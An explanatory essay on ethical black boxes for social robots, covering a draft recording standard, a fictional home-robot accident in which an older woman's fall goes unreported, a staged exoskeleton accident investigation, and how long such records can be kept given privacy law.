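Aircraft accident investigators rely on flight recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes an equivalent for robots that interact with people, and presents a draft standard for it. An ethical black box securely records what a robot senses, decides and does, with the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the box is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

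The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and camera images at most once every ten seconds. The box records commands and replies as they happen. It can also store sound, battery level, Wi-Fi status, and each decision and the reason for it. But almost all of these fields are optional, including the decision, so a box could meet the standard without recording why the robot failed to call for help.

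*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the internal states of a robot's ethical governor are crucial to investigating an accident. For SLEEC@run.time, that would mean storing the conditions, the clause that applied, the resulting obligation and whether the robot carried it out. The record should also include the version of the rules, because an administrator may have replaced them since the accident.

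Winfield and colleagues want robots to use such records to answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that a robot would then have to read its own black box, which breaks the design in which it only writes to the box. A separate copy of recent decisions would let the robot explain itself without accessing the records kept as evidence.

### Rose's fall

The same research group's *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) shows through a fictional case how investigators might use a black box. Rose, an older woman with a home robot, climbs on a chair to reach a kitchen cupboard and falls. The robot raises no alarm, and a neighbour eventually finds her.

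The box holds the previous 24 hours of data. It shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in Rose's home, including around the time she fell. The robot's own sensors were giving faulty readings, probably because a cleaner had repeatedly wiped it with disinfectant. The robot had asked for help with its connection, but only by speaking to Rose, who probably didn't understand the problem. The box contains no record of a fall.

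The investigators use why-because analysis, which links events by asking whether one would still have happened without the other. They find that Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm were separate accidents with different causes. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped, because its signal also went through the hub. Even if the robot had heard her or seen her fall, it could not have alerted anyone without the connection.

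They therefore first recommend a backup link over the mobile phone network. They also want the robot to report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose, and the hub to be able to make emergency calls itself.

Because the robot never registered a fall, a formal check of its fall rule would have missed all this, and an enforcer's log would have shown no breach of that rule while Rose lay in the kitchen. If SLEEC@run.time ran on a separate computer, as it did in the tests, it would also need a plan for lost connections, because the robot might otherwise continue its ordinary tasks without any rules.

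### A mock accident with an exoskeleton

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* describes an accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024 so that others could investigate it. "Paul", a warehouse worker, wore a real powered exoskeleton on his arms. He argued with his co-worker "Mike", and Mike fell in the scuffle. Paul then ignored advice to take a break and kept lifting boxes without a supervisor. The exoskeleton lost power, a box hit his face, and a colleague found him unconscious. The organisers deliberately cut the power while he was not moving a box.

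The black box recorded 12 values every second. Six came from the muscle sensors and the signals that drive the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of an unplanned fault, the box captured no muscle-sensor data that day.

Two volunteer investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log. They reached different levels of confidence about the two accidents:

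| Question | Evidence in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did Paul use the exoskeleton to push Mike? | No arm movement at the time, but no muscle data | Perhaps not; low confidence |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Every value dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power; high confidence |

The first conclusion is suitably cautious. Paul could also have pushed Mike with his shoulder, which a sensor on his elbow might not register.

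The second is right, since the organisers had cut the power, but the log alone doesn't quite prove it, because a fault in the black box could also produce the zeros. The paper notes this later, despite calling the zeros unambiguous evidence, and recommends a "heartbeat", a regular record confirming that the robot is on and working. Witnesses helped settle the matter in this case. Paul said the device had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the exoskeleton had stiffened.

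Besides a fail-safe for lost power, the investigators recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors, a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a firm rule that wearers obey a manager's instruction to stop. Afterwards they thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. They also found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to plot or replay it.

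One staged accident cannot show how well the method works in general. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written *Robot Accident Investigation*, so people new to the approach might find it harder to use. The exercise shows that investigators can establish a power failure from 12 recorded numbers a second, even without a camera.

Somebody must also be responsible for investigating accidents. In 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation* found no social-robot equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators. A care home in England could report an accident to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but according to the paper, neither was likely to have the necessary expertise. For an accident in a private home, the family might have to rely on the manufacturer, which may not want to find a fault in its own product.

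### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A black box in a home records a person's private life in case something goes wrong. One image every ten seconds comes to 8,640 images a day, or roughly 2.7 gigabytes at the image size in the draft standard's example, about 300 kilobytes. A 128-gigabyte memory card would hold about seven weeks of images before overwriting began. The card's capacity would then determine how long the images are kept, whereas European data protection law limits storage to what the purpose requires. Designers should therefore set a deletion time for each kind of record.

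The two accidents suggest which records are worth keeping:

| Record | Use to an investigator | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, Wi-Fi status and heartbeat | Shows lost power or a lost connection | Little about the person |
| Conditions, clauses and obligations | Shows why the robot called or didn't | Illness, distress and refusals |
| Muscle signals | Could help show whether a wearer tried to push | The wearer's physical condition |
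| Images and sound | Could show a fall or a scuffle | Intimate details of the patient and anyone nearby |

The least private records were enough to explain the power failure and much of what went wrong for Rose. A manufacturer could keep them for months with little risk to privacy. The decision records are more sensitive, because an entry such as "patient refused a call; call withheld" contains health data and a private choice. They are also the only direct evidence of whether the robot respected Rose's refusal, so she has a strong interest in having them kept long enough for her to complain.

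Images and sound need much shorter limits. The robot could hold the last hour in temporary storage and save it only after an emergency. But if only a detected fall triggers saving, the robot will delete the evidence whenever it misses a fall, as Rose's robot did. A lost connection or an unusually long period without movement should also trigger saving. A button on the robot could let a neighbour or paramedic stop it from deleting the recording.

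Winfield and colleagues consider it irresponsible to use a social robot without a black box. Their view is persuasive for records of power, connection and decisions, since without them nobody could establish why a robot left someone on the floor. It is less persuasive for a camera in a bathroom. It could be reasonable to require patients to accept the basic log as a condition of having the robot, but let them refuse pictures and sound once someone has explained that an investigator may be unable to find out what happened to them without these recordings.
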